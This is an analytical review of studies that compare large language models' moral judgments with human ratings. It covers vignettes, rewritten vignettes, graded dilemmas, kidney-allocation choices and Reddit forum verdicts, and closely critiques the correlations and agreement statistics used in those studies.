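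*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, and found that agreement with human responses varied from one experiment to the next.

### How easy items raise a correlation

Suppose people rate 20 vignettes from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They give eight clearly bad acts an average of −3 and eight clearly good acts an average of 3. Opinion is mixed on the remaining four, which average 1, 1, −1 and −1. A model matches the average ratings exactly on the 16 easy vignettes. On the other four, it answers −1 where people average 1, and 1 where they average −1.

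Both sets of ratings average zero, so the correlation can be calculated by multiplying the two ratings of each vignette, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared human ratings, which is the same as the model's. The 16 easy vignettes contribute 9 each to the sum of products and the four hard ones contribute −1 each, for a total of 140. The sum of squares is 148, so the correlation is 0.95, the same as the figure for GPT-3.5. On the four hard vignettes alone, the correlation is −1, the lowest possible. The problem isn't visible in the average miss either, which is only 0.4 points.

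This happens because a vignette's weight in the calculation grows with the square of its distance from the average, so an act 3 points from the average counts nine times as much as one 1 point away. Collections of vignettes usually contain many acts far from the average. *Impression formation stimuli* by Mickelberg and colleagues, one of the five collections used in the 2023 study, has mean ratings that span its whole morality scale.

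The effect is even stronger in real data. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate 30 of the 464 vignettes again. Sixteen describe good acts and 14 describe bad ones, and every human average is at least 1.96 points from neutral. The ratings of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, correlated with the human averages at 0.99. By the published averages, a program that gave every good act one number and every bad act another would also reach 0.99. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people is −0.09 among the good acts alone and 0.56 among the bad acts. These groups are small and the averages within them lie close together, so the two figures are weak evidence of how finely GPT-4o-mini grades acts within each group. The 0.99 is no evidence of this, because it shows only that the model can tell good acts, such as helping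 a man in a wheelchair across the street, from bad ones, such as shaking a baby.

Small models also do well on this kind of test. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports correlations with human moral ratings of 0.97 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.91 for Gemma-2 9B and 0.98 for Gemma-3 27B. However, the same models did not fully separate morality from grammar. Their ratings of how grammatical the sentences were correlated at 0.37 to 0.43 with human ratings of how moral the described acts were.

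In a *Scientific Reports* paper whose title begins "ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments", Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University and his colleagues compared 940 people's average ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 behind the 0.95 correlation. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions again correlated highly with the human ratings but differed clearly from them on 52 of the 60 situations. Both models rated good and neutral acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower. One model used only 9 distinct scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, so the models gave the same score to situations that people rated quite differently.

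The importance of the 52 depends on the size of the gaps, because with this many raters even a modest gap is easy to distinguish from zero. The direction of the errors is more informative. A model that exaggerates in both directions will still correlate highly with human ratings, and its exaggeration will matter most for acts that people consider neither very good nor very bad.

### Changing a few words

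Schröder and colleagues suspected that the models did well because the vignettes closely resembled their training text, so they picked 30 vignettes to rewrite. Each rewrite changed only a few words, sometimes a single letter, but changed the meaning a great deal. For example, cutting off an elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him, and campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became campaigning to release rightfully convicted ones. In all, 374 people rated either the originals or the rewritten versions from −4 to 4. The instructions warned both people and models that some behaviors might seem bizarre and that these were not errors.

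The team tested four models, including Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million responses from psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, rewritten | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
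| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On average, people changed their ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini changed its ratings by 0.4. People's rating of the campaign for prisoners fell from 2.6 to −1.35 when the prisoners were guilty, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at 3.8. Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to how similar two texts look rather than to what they mean.

That explains part of the drop, but the rewriting also increased disagreement among people. The average standard deviation of the human ratings rose from 1.58 to 2.23, with increases on 28 of the 30 vignettes. The average ratings also moved toward the middle of the scale. All but two of the rewritten vignettes have a human average within 1.9 points of neutral, closer than any of the originals. A high correlation is easier to maintain when ratings fall at the two ends of the scale, as they did for the originals,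 so the correlation would probably have fallen somewhat even for a model that understood every sentence.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings stayed near the ends of the scale. People's average ratings were 2.9 points from neutral on the original vignettes and 1.1 on the rewritten versions, while GPT-4o-mini's were 3.8 and 3.5. It gave a strong verdict on nearly every rewritten vignette, although people were lukewarm or split on most of them.

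People probably disagreed about the rewritten vignettes for different reasons. Working to free rightfully convicted prisoners had the largest spread of ratings of all, and it raises a real moral question, which people who believe in mercy will answer differently from people who believe in just punishment. Other items are close to nonsense, such as "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten." Helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" got an average rating of 1.76 with a wide spread, perhaps because some raters took it to mean helping him across.

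The average ratings were reliable even though raters disagreed. Each version had roughly 187 raters, so with a standard deviation of 2.23, the average for a vignette is uncertain by only about 0.16 points, while the averages vary by about 1.3 points from one rewritten vignette to another. The averages from two separate groups of that size would have correlated at about 0.98, so sampling noise explains almost none of the models' drop to 0.53.

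### Repeats with newer models

*LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the 2023 study, answered the criticism with new data. The team took 72 of the original vignettes and wrote a new version of each, changing how much the act helped or harmed, whether the person meant it, or how vulnerable the victim was. They collected ratings from 727 people matched to the US population by age, gender and ethnicity. Across all 144 vignettes, the models' correlation with the average human ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The correlation was 0.89 to 0.95 on the rewritten vignettes and 0.97 to 0.98 on the originals, but the models' errors were not significantly larger on the rewritten ones.

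Here, too, the models rank differently by correlation than by size of error. GPT-5 had the highest correlation but a mean squared error of 1.00, so its ratings were typically off by about one point. Qwen-3-32B, a much smaller model, had a mean squared error of 0.57. When the team split the human raters into random halves, the two halves' average ratings differed by 0.23 points on average, much less than GPT-5's typical error. Unlike GPT-3.5 on the original vignettes, GPT-5 did not lean consistently towards harsh or lenient ratings.

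The new rewrites show that the models can handle unfamiliar wording when the sentences make sense. The rewrites show less about contested cases, because they were hardly more divisive than the originals, with an average standard deviation of 1.37 compared with 1.32.

The same paper also tests two models on questions closer to public controversy. The International Social Survey Programme asks people about family life and gender roles, and its 2022 round covers 32 countries. Dillion and colleagues had the models estimate each country's average answer to 36 of these questions. GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the real averages at 0.60, and Llama 3.3 70B's at 0.50. Averages on questions like these tend to lie closer together than averages for theft and rescue, so the narrower range probably explains part of the difference from the vignette results. GPT-4.1's estimates were most accurate for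 the United States and least accurate for Japan. The team also gave Llama the age, sex, religion and other details of real respondents and had it predict each person's answers. The correlation was 0.28 across 547,419 answers, so predicting individual answers was much harder than predicting country averages.

### Error and disagreement

The 2026 paper also has the most direct evidence on whether models do worse where people disagree. Dillion and colleagues asked people how confusing they found each vignette, including the 60 that Schröder's team had used. People found the versions rewritten by Schröder's team clearly more confusing than any other group of vignettes. They also disagreed more about the rewritten versions, with an average standard deviation of 1.66, compared with 1.30 for the matching originals.

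The researchers then pooled the four models' ratings of all 204 vignettes and found that the models made larger errors where people disagreed more. When the standard deviation of the human ratings was one point higher, the error was about one point larger on the scale from −4 to 4. Confusion also predicted larger errors. When the analysis included both, each still predicted larger errors, but a one-point higher standard deviation went with an error about 0.7 points larger, so confusing wording accounts for some of the link with disagreement but not most of it. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the very small p-values suggest, because the four models rated the same vignettes and often err on the same ones.

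Dillion and colleagues use these results to defend the models. On the vignettes from Schröder's team, the models' error was 1.08 points larger on the rewritten versions than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63, and adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the vignettes were largely to blame. But with only 30 pairs, the 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the gap may have vanished or may not have shrunk at all. And if models really are worse on contested cases, adjusting for disagreement will shrink the gap for that reason. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't exclude models doing worse on harder items, and they call the models' trouble with high-disagreement vignettes an important limitation.

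The link is still hard to interpret because, on a scale with fixed ends, disagreement and a middling average tend to go together. If nearly everyone rates an act 4, the average is close to 4 and the spread is small, whereas an average near zero leaves room for a wide spread. A model that answers near the ends of the scale, as GPT-4o-mini did, will therefore have larger errors on vignettes that divide people, but also on vignettes that everyone agrees are neutral. To separate the effect of disagreement from that of a middling average, researchers would have to compare vignettes with the same near-zero average, some where raters agreed and some where they split into opposing camps. Dillion and colleagues do not report that comparison.

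## Experiments with written dilemmas graded by difficulty

In the vignette studies, researchers learned how far people disagreed only after the ratings came in. Other researchers set the difficulty in advance by writing some cases with an obvious answer and some without one, then check whether models respond to the two kinds differently. MoralChoice, the survey that includes the case of the dying mother, works this way. Scherrer and colleagues gave it to 28 models from seven companies in May and June 2023. All of those models are long out of date, but later researchers have reused the scenarios and the method.

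Each scenario tests one of ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert set out as common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do your duty". In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is clearly worse, as when a driver approaching a pedestrian can slow down or accelerate. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, there are moral objections to both actions.

### How a model's choice becomes a number

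A model's answer can change if the two options swap places, so Scherrer and colleagues put each scenario to each model in six forms. They used three wordings (choose A or B, repeat the option you prefer, or say yes or no to whether you prefer one action to the other), each with the two actions in both orders. They collected ten answers per form for the hard scenarios and five for the easy ones. The action likelihood is the share of a form's answers that choose an action, and the marginal action likelihood is the average of those shares over the six forms. If a model refuses the mother's request in 48 of 60 answers, its marginal action likelihood for refusing is 0.8.

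They measured uncertainty with entropy. For two actions with likelihoods p and 1 − p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is 0 if the model always picks the same action, 1 if it picks each half of the time, and about 0.7 if it splits 80 to 20.

Most models chose the commonsense action in the easy scenarios and had high entropy in the hard ones. The smallest models were uncertain even in the easy scenarios. In a few easy scenarios, often about sports or games, at least seven of the 28 models strongly favoured the worse action, such as faking a foul in basketball or taking a shortcut in a marathon. In the hard scenarios, seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3, had an average entropy of only 0.7.

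However, a model can have high entropy either because it is unsure or because its answer depends on how the question is worded. A model that always picks the first action listed, for example, flips its choice when the order is swapped, so its marginal action likelihood is 0.5 and its entropy is 1, the same as for an unsure model. Scherrer and colleagues added two measures to tell these cases apart. The first is the average entropy within a single form of the question, which is 0 for the model that always picks the first action. The second is a consistency score, equal to 1 minus the average divergence between the likelihoods in each form and the overall average. It is also 0 for this model, and it is 1 for a model that ignores the wording. By these measures, most of the 28 models answered any one form with confidence, and some of them changed their answer with the form. A group of open-source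 models was both consistent and unsure. Some of the apparent uncertainty about hard dilemmas was therefore sensitivity to wording.

Four of the firmest models (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) also agreed with one another. Their marginal action likelihoods on the hard scenarios all correlated with one another at 0.75 or more, but at 0.28 or less with those of any model in the mostly open-source group. All four refused to help the mother die, and all four chose to continue a revolution that would cost lives but might free many others. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave these models opinions that carried over to ambiguous cases. They did not test this, and the models also differed in other ways, including size.

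### Who decided that the hard cases were hard

Three outside raters checked each easy scenario and were unanimous 90% of the time. For the hard half, the team relied on its own judgment of difficulty. Raters labeled only which rules each action would break, after instructions warned them that many of the situations were deliberately ambiguous. They were unanimous on 70% of those labels, compared with 83% for the easy half. This is some evidence that the hard scenarios were less clear, but a rater can be unsure whether an action counts as deceiving someone and still be sure that it is wrong.

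Some of the hard scenarios don't look very hard. In one, an employer is using banned pesticides, and the choice is to expose this or keep quiet. In another, a friend who has already completed papers for other students offers to help with a final paper for a price. People might keep quiet about the pesticides out of fear for their jobs, but I doubt many would defend doing so. The scenarios may have come out this way because the team instructed an OpenAI model to add a detail that made breaking the rule more attractive, and a strong temptation to do wrong does not make it unclear what is right.

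This makes the firm answers of 2023 hard to interpret. A model that always chooses "expose the employer" may be overconfident, or it may be giving the answer that nearly everybody would give. The easy and hard scenarios also differ in ways unrelated to morality. Situation descriptions average 15 words in the easy ones and 36 in the hard ones. GPT-4 wrote the easy scenarios, under instructions to make the right choice obvious, and was then one of the models surveyed.

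There is better evidence on how much people agree about dilemmas of this kind, though it comes from a different collection and only three raters. DailyDilemmas is a set of everyday moral quandaries written to test models. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, adapted 100 of them to study whether models treat people differently when an ethnic identity is spelled out or hidden in a puzzle. In one, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students and must decide whether to report it. The raters chose an action for each dilemma from the text alone, then chose again after reading what would follow from each option.

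The three raters' chance-corrected agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.32 on the first choice and 0.36 on the second. Any two raters picked the same action 65% to 69% of the time. With two options per choice, that means all three agreed on about half of the dilemmas and split two to one on the rest.

Carelessness is unlikely to explain why the raters disagreed about what to do, because the same raters almost always agreed on which option was better for the person described in the same dilemmas (kappa = 0.92). Missing information doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement either. Telling the raters the consequences raised their agreement only slightly, although the consequences supplied by the dataset didn't include the facts about the past that people often want to know.

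Shafiei and colleagues also compared 14 models with the majority of the three votes. When both the models and the raters had read the consequences, agreement ranged from 64% to 85%, and 11 of the 14 models scored between 72% and 81%. A judge that got every unanimous dilemma right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 76%. As with the three judges in the earlier arithmetic, a score in the seventies therefore can't show whether a model sides with the majority on the disputed dilemmas or only guesses. A typical rater matches the majority on about 84% of dilemmas, but this figure is inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

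### Firmer answers from newer models

Newer models show little of the earlier uncertainty on the hard half of MoralChoice. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 of the 680 hard scenarios to 22 newer models, with the same three wordings, both orders and ten repetitions. The median likelihood of choosing the action that breaks the rule was below 0.5 for 19 of the 22 models. At most companies, newer models followed the rules more firmly than older ones, with medians below 0.25. A model with a median that low breaks the rule in fewer than a quarter of its answers on at least half of the scenarios.

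A model that is firm on these scenarios is also firm on some that probably divide people. Yuan and colleagues, whose test contains only hard dilemmas, found a strong preference for truth over loyalty. The same preference appears in a MoralChoice scenario where a best friend at work wins a promotion by taking credit for a colleague's contributions. All four of the firm, like-minded models of 2023 would tell the colleague. People may well lean the same way, since most of Shafiei and colleagues' raters would report the bullying teacher. To tell whether the models differ from people, one would need to know what share of people put truth first in each dilemma.

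Sauter and Schirmer mainly wanted to know whether models respond to morally relevant details as people do. In one of their dilemmas, the reader can save a gang's hostages only by killing the gang's leader. They had GPT-4o write up to three variations of each scenario and reviewed them by hand. The consequentialist variation states the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"). The emotional one describes the suffering vividly, for example by mentioning terrified screams, and the relational one replaces strangers with people close to the reader, such as family. This produced 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations.

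All three kinds of detail made nearly every model more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Rule-following models shifted about as much as the others. The consequentialist variations had the largest average effect across models, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships.

The researchers then asked 132 people about 20 of the scenarios, showing each person only one version of each. People also became more willing to break the rule, but the sizes of the effects ranked in the reverse order of the models'. People shifted by 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the description was emotional, and 8.3 when it stated the benefit.

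These human figures are rough. If each version went to an equal share of the participants, about 33 people judged each one, and the gap between 12.2 and 8.3 is about one and a half standard errors, so another sample could reverse the order. The shifts measured for individual scenarios are even less certain, each with a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift.

That affects the study's other comparison, in which Sauter and Schirmer asked whether the scenarios that moved people most also moved each model most. They concluded that matching people on the original scenarios is not associated with matching their shifts. The table shows the model they list for each provider. A model agrees with the survey on an original scenario when both fall into the same one of three categories (against the rule, for it, or between 40% and 60%). The other columns are rank correlations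 between the human shifts and the model's.

| Model | Agreement on original scenarios | Consequentialist | Emotional | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

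With 20 scenarios, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, and at most three of the 18 correlations do. Two of those three belong to OpenHermes, which agreed with people on 7 of the 20 original scenarios. These results fit the researchers' conclusion, but the human shifts are so noisy that even a model that responded exactly as people do would get a modest correlation. The agreement column is also noisy. With only 33 voters, a scenario that divides the population evenly would land outside the 40–60% band more than a quarter of the time by chance.

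Sauter and Schirmer also showed that engineers can adjust how much a model responds to these details. In Llama 3.1 8B, they computed the average difference between the model's internal activations on the original and the changed scenarios. Adding this difference while the model was answering made it respond more strongly to the details, and subtracting it weakened or reversed the response. These adjustments lowered scores on tests of general ability by 1 to 3 percentage points. Anyone using this method has to decide how strongly a model should respond to a plea on behalf of family, and the survey is too small to establish how strongly people respond.

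### Details that should make no difference

A good judge should respond to some of those details, since saving one's own child arguably justifies more than saving a stranger, but a bad smell is clearly irrelevant. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short unrelated stories before MoralChoice scenarios, joined by the word "Later". They took the stories from a database in which people had rated how pleasant each text was. Ten were pleasant, such as a picnic, ten were neutral, such as getting ready for work, and ten were unpleasant, such as a foul smell. They left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from a duty.

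The idea comes from experiments in which pleasant smells, such as cinnamon rolls, made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less so. Critics question whether those experiments are valid.

The experiment tested Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. After an unpleasant story, all four became less likely to follow the moral rule in the easy scenarios, and Llama 3.2 3B dropped by more than 30 points on average. In the hard scenarios, the drop was statistically significant only for Llama and Qwen. This pattern is unsurprising, because a model that nearly always picks the right action in an easy scenario has more room to get worse.

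The 30 points overstate the effect of the story's mood. Any story, even a pleasant one, lowered Llama's score, and the largest drop for any model from a neutral story to an unpleasant one was a little over 10 points, so most of Llama's drop came from having extra text to read at all. Three of the four models are also very small and ran on two consumer graphics cards. In a second test, models called everyday actions good, acceptable or wrong. The answers of GPT-4.1, the only large model, did not change significantly, while Qwen's probability of answering "It's wrong" rose by more than 20 points after an unpleasant story.

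Even on the easy scenarios, where outside raters agreed, the verdicts of small models depended on what came before the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* examines a related weakness in verdicts on reworded forum posts. Agreement on consensus cases is safer to assume for large models answering clean test questions than for small models in the middle of a long conversation.

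### Who gets the kidney

The most complete comparison of clear and contested cases uses dilemmas about which of two patients should receive a single donor kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) reused dilemmas from earlier experiments on people, so every case came with human votes. They tested nine models on these dilemmas, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The dilemmas leave out medical compatibility, logistics and the law, and the researchers do not present them as a test of how a model would allocate real kidneys.

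The first experiment uses 14 pairs of patients, who vary in age, drinking habits and how many family members depend on them. In nine pairs the patients differ in only one respect, and the other five involve a trade-off. Each model went through all 14 pairs 60 times, and the researchers compared its answers with people's.

Models mostly agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or only in drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They agreed less when dependents were involved. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependents, whereas most people chose the one with more. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependents when nothing else differed, but their choices didn't match people's when age and drinking differed too.

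Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the most common choice. For the eight models with a published figure, the share ranged from 0.2% for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models nearly always gave the same answer to the same question, even when people were divided.

One-sidedness isn't obviously a fault in a model, since individual people are one-sided too. Dickerson and colleagues respond that they are not treating a model as a population. They argue that a hospital or website would use the same system for every request, so its users as a group would encounter whatever spread of answers that system gives. This is a good reply for a system that many people rely on.

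In the second experiment, 289 people and 30 runs of each model compared eight kinds of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. People and models all agreed on which two kinds ranked highest and which two ranked lowest. Among the four in between, people tended to give age more weight than drinking, while many models did the reverse. Two Gemini models matched the human order exactly.

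Several models also applied one criterion without exception. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker. People usually favoured the younger patient too, but some would choose the older one if the younger one drank heavily and was seriously ill. A model can therefore weigh each consideration in the same direction as people do and still disagree with them when considerations conflict.

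For the third experiment, Dickerson and colleagues used scenarios that Boerstler and colleagues had designed to be either clear or divisive. In the clear scenarios, one patient is better on every count. Typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and so did the models. The divisive scenarios set one consideration against another, and in several of them most models preferred the patient whom most people had turned down. People would overlook serious crimes if the patient had children or drank moderately, but the models often would not. The models also gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity.

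The models lean consistently, and on these scenarios they often lean against the majority. This is stronger evidence of disagreement than a low agreement score on contested cases, which random answers would also produce. But the study reports these results mainly as averages over models, so it is hard to tell from them how any particular model would do.

### Flipping a coin

Models might look more decisive than they are because the question forces them to choose. MoralChoice even forbade models to begin an answer with "I cannot". Dickerson and colleagues repeated their first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin between the two patients. People used it across nearly all of the pairs. Models hardly ever did, except Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still used it much less than people. The researchers also tried other wordings of the option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I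 need more information". The wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision remained rare.

They then tried to train models to be indecisive. They used decisions by 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of patients, and took each person's first 30 decisions as training data (3,960 in all) and the remaining 1,320 as the test. They trained four open models with a method that adjusts a small number of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they fitted a small neural network and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, to the same decisions. The table gives the share of test decisions each predicted correctly.

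| | Two options, before training | Two options, after | With coin flip, before training | With coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Small neural network | | 76.6% | | 66.6% |
| Decision tree | | 77.6% | | 64.4% |

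Before training, the four models did little better than chance on the two-option version. Training improved each by at least 15 points and brought their general leanings closer to people's. The models had chosen the lighter drinker much less often than people did, but after training they chose the lighter drinker about as often as people did. Their choices about dependents shifted in the same way.

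A decision tree trained only on these patients did as well as the best language model, so whatever Qwen had learned about medicine or fairness from its training text didn't help it here. Because even the trained models got many decisions wrong, Dickerson and colleagues conclude that they failed to learn people's subtler preferences. Part of the shortfall was probably unavoidable, though, because a model that sees only the two patients can do no better than match the majority. On the 14 pairs of the first experiment, where 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, the highest possible accuracy would have been about 83%. The maximum for these test decisions may be different, but if it is similar, Qwen was within about six points of it.

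Training also made the models flip coins, which none of them had done before. They then did so in a substantial share of their answers, but more than 60% of these flips were on decisions where the person had chosen a patient. When the person had flipped a coin, the models picked a patient more than 75% of the time.

Dickerson and colleagues conclude that training on a few thousand decisions can make a model hesitate more without teaching it when to hesitate. This may be true, but the figures don't quite establish it, because people differ in how readily they hesitate. If each person flipped a coin on a random quarter of the pairs, three-quarters of one person's flips would fall on pairs where another person didn't flip. A fair test would measure how often two people hesitate over the same pair and compare that with how often the model and a person do.

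## Forum votes on real disputes

Most of the written dilemmas have three human verdicts or none. On the forum r/AmItheAsshole, dozens of people comment on each dispute, so researchers can measure how divided opinion is and check whether a model's answers divide in the same way. The people who post the disputes also say they really happened.

### Thirty-two votes per dilemma

Russo and colleagues started with 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. They were concerned that models tend to side with the narrator and, having been trained on so much Reddit text, might recall a verdict instead of judging the case. They therefore had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's characteristic wording, then asked the same model three times whether the retelling still looked like a post from the forum. The dataset contains the 1,618 dilemmas (7.2%) that the model never flagged.

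As a check on the retellings, 100 people read either originals or retellings and answered multiple-choice questions about who was telling the story, what the issue was and which action was in dispute. Readers of the retellings chose the same answer as most readers of the originals 86% to 92% of the time.

The team then put the dilemmas to ten models from six families, including o1, three versions of Claude and Llama 3 70B. Each model judged each dilemma about 32 times, once per human vote. The score is the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts, so a lower score means closer agreement. The team also tested a council that pools the verdicts of all ten models.

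Across all the dilemmas, the average gap was 0.22 for the council. The GPT models were the best single models, with gaps of about 0.25 (0.23 for o1), and the other seven models had gaps of 0.29 to 0.34. On the dilemmas nearest an even split, the gap rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models. Russo and colleagues conclude that models match people when people agree, and that the match gets much worse as disagreement grows.

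The table compares these figures with those of three imaginary judges. The five consensus bands are equal in size, so the average for the upper four can be calculated from the other two columns. The imaginary judges' figures are based on the assumptions that consensus scores are spread evenly within each band and that each judge answers 32 times.

| Judge | All dilemmas | Consensus 0.5–0.6 | Upper four bands |
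|---|---|---|---|
| Council of ten models | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| GPT models | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Always gives the majority verdict | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Flips a coin every time | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Answers in human proportions | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The overall averages are not very informative. The GPT models did as well as a judge that always follows the majority and about as well as random guessing.

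The slope Russo and colleagues found is also no evidence that models judge worse when people disagree. For a judge that always gives the majority verdict, arithmetic alone makes the gap grow by 0.25 between the upper bands and the lowest one. That is more than twice the growth for the GPT models (0.11) and the council (0.10).

In the lowest band, a judge that divided as people do would have a gap of about 0.10 by chance, and the models' gaps were three times that. A judge would have a gap of 0.34 if it gave the majority verdict in 89% of its runs on a dilemma that split people 55 to 45. The models were much more one-sided than the commenters as a group, though less so than a judge that always gives the same verdict. Russo and colleagues also report in their preprint that when models settled on one verdict in these cases, it was usually "acceptable".

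The models also failed to follow the majority consistently. The team repeated the test at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the gaps grew to 0.29 for o1, 0.34 for GPT-4o mini and 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge that never varies has a gap of 0.25 if it always takes the majority side, and its gap is on average 0.5 larger on dilemmas where it takes the minority side. If the models took the minority side equally often in every band, o1 did so on about 8% of the dilemmas, GPT-4o mini on 18% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 32%.

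Giving models the commenters' demographics did not help. The gap was 0.29 when prompts told the model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender, in the proportions found on the forum, and 0.27 when the team inferred a profile from the other forums where commenters had posted.

The sizes of the dataset's five bands complicate all of these comparisons. The bands hold 324, 324, 324, 323 and 323 dilemmas, and fixed bands would be unlikely to come out so even by chance. They also don't seem to have been balanced in a later step, since the filter alone accounts for the dataset's size. The bands may instead be fifths of a ranked list. If so, and if the dilemmas lean towards agreement, a judge that follows the majority would score better than 0.25, and the models would look worse by comparison.

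The comparison is also complicated because people voted on the original posts, while models judged retellings. The check on the retellings covered the facts of each story, but not whether readers would reach the same verdict. One retelling describes a 16-year-old cashier whose sister, a 20-year-old supervisor at the same restaurant, writes her up over a rule she hadn't known about. The forum voted on whoever wrote the post, but the retelling doesn't identify the writer. Models were asked about "the main actor", who could be either sister. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from models judging the wrong person.

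### Which values the reasons mention

Commenters and models both gave reasons with their verdicts, and Russo and colleagues compared the values behind them. They used a program to extract moral values from all the reasons, which produced 3,783 distinct expressions such as "emotional well-being of your brother". They grouped these by similarity, had GPT-4o mini label the groups, and asked five people to correct the result. Four of the five arrived at the same list of 60 values.

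Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models' top ten accounted for 81.6% of all their mentions and the human top ten for 35.2%. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's, while care made up 12.7% and 3.9%. People mentioned some values more often than models did, including inclusivity, convenience, communication and child welfare.

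A user would see this difference in the text. A model that puts autonomy first will tend to find no fault with anyone who refused a request, such as the poster who wouldn't pay for a brother's graduate school. Russo and colleagues think the narrow range of values contributes to the one-sided verdicts, and prompts that supplied values drawn from human reasons reduced the gap.

But the human reasons came from many people, each with their own vocabulary and concerns, while ten models wrote all the others, responding to the same request for a concise explanation. One person who wrote thousands of verdicts would probably return to favorite values too, though the dataset can't show how often. The difference was smaller on a 0 to 1 measure of how varied the values were within each dilemma, with people at 0.57 and models at 0.46. This difference was larger on the disputed dilemmas.

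### Seven models and the official verdict

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 unaltered posts from October 2022 to March 2023, along with the forum's definitions of its five verdict codes, and ran each model two or three times. For the human verdict they used the forum's rule that the highest-scoring comment decides. By that rule the forum cleared 76.4% of posters (NTA) and blamed 17% (YTA). For the other dataset, the published paper by Russo and colleagues gives 63% of votes as YTA and 27% as NTA, while their preprint has the labels the other way round. Given these shares, the preprint's version is much more plausible for this forum.

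| | Clears poster (NTA) | Blames poster (YTA) | Alpha with the forum | Alpha with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 76.4% | 17.0% | | |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% | −0.29 | 0.37 |
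| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% | −0.52 | 0.71 |

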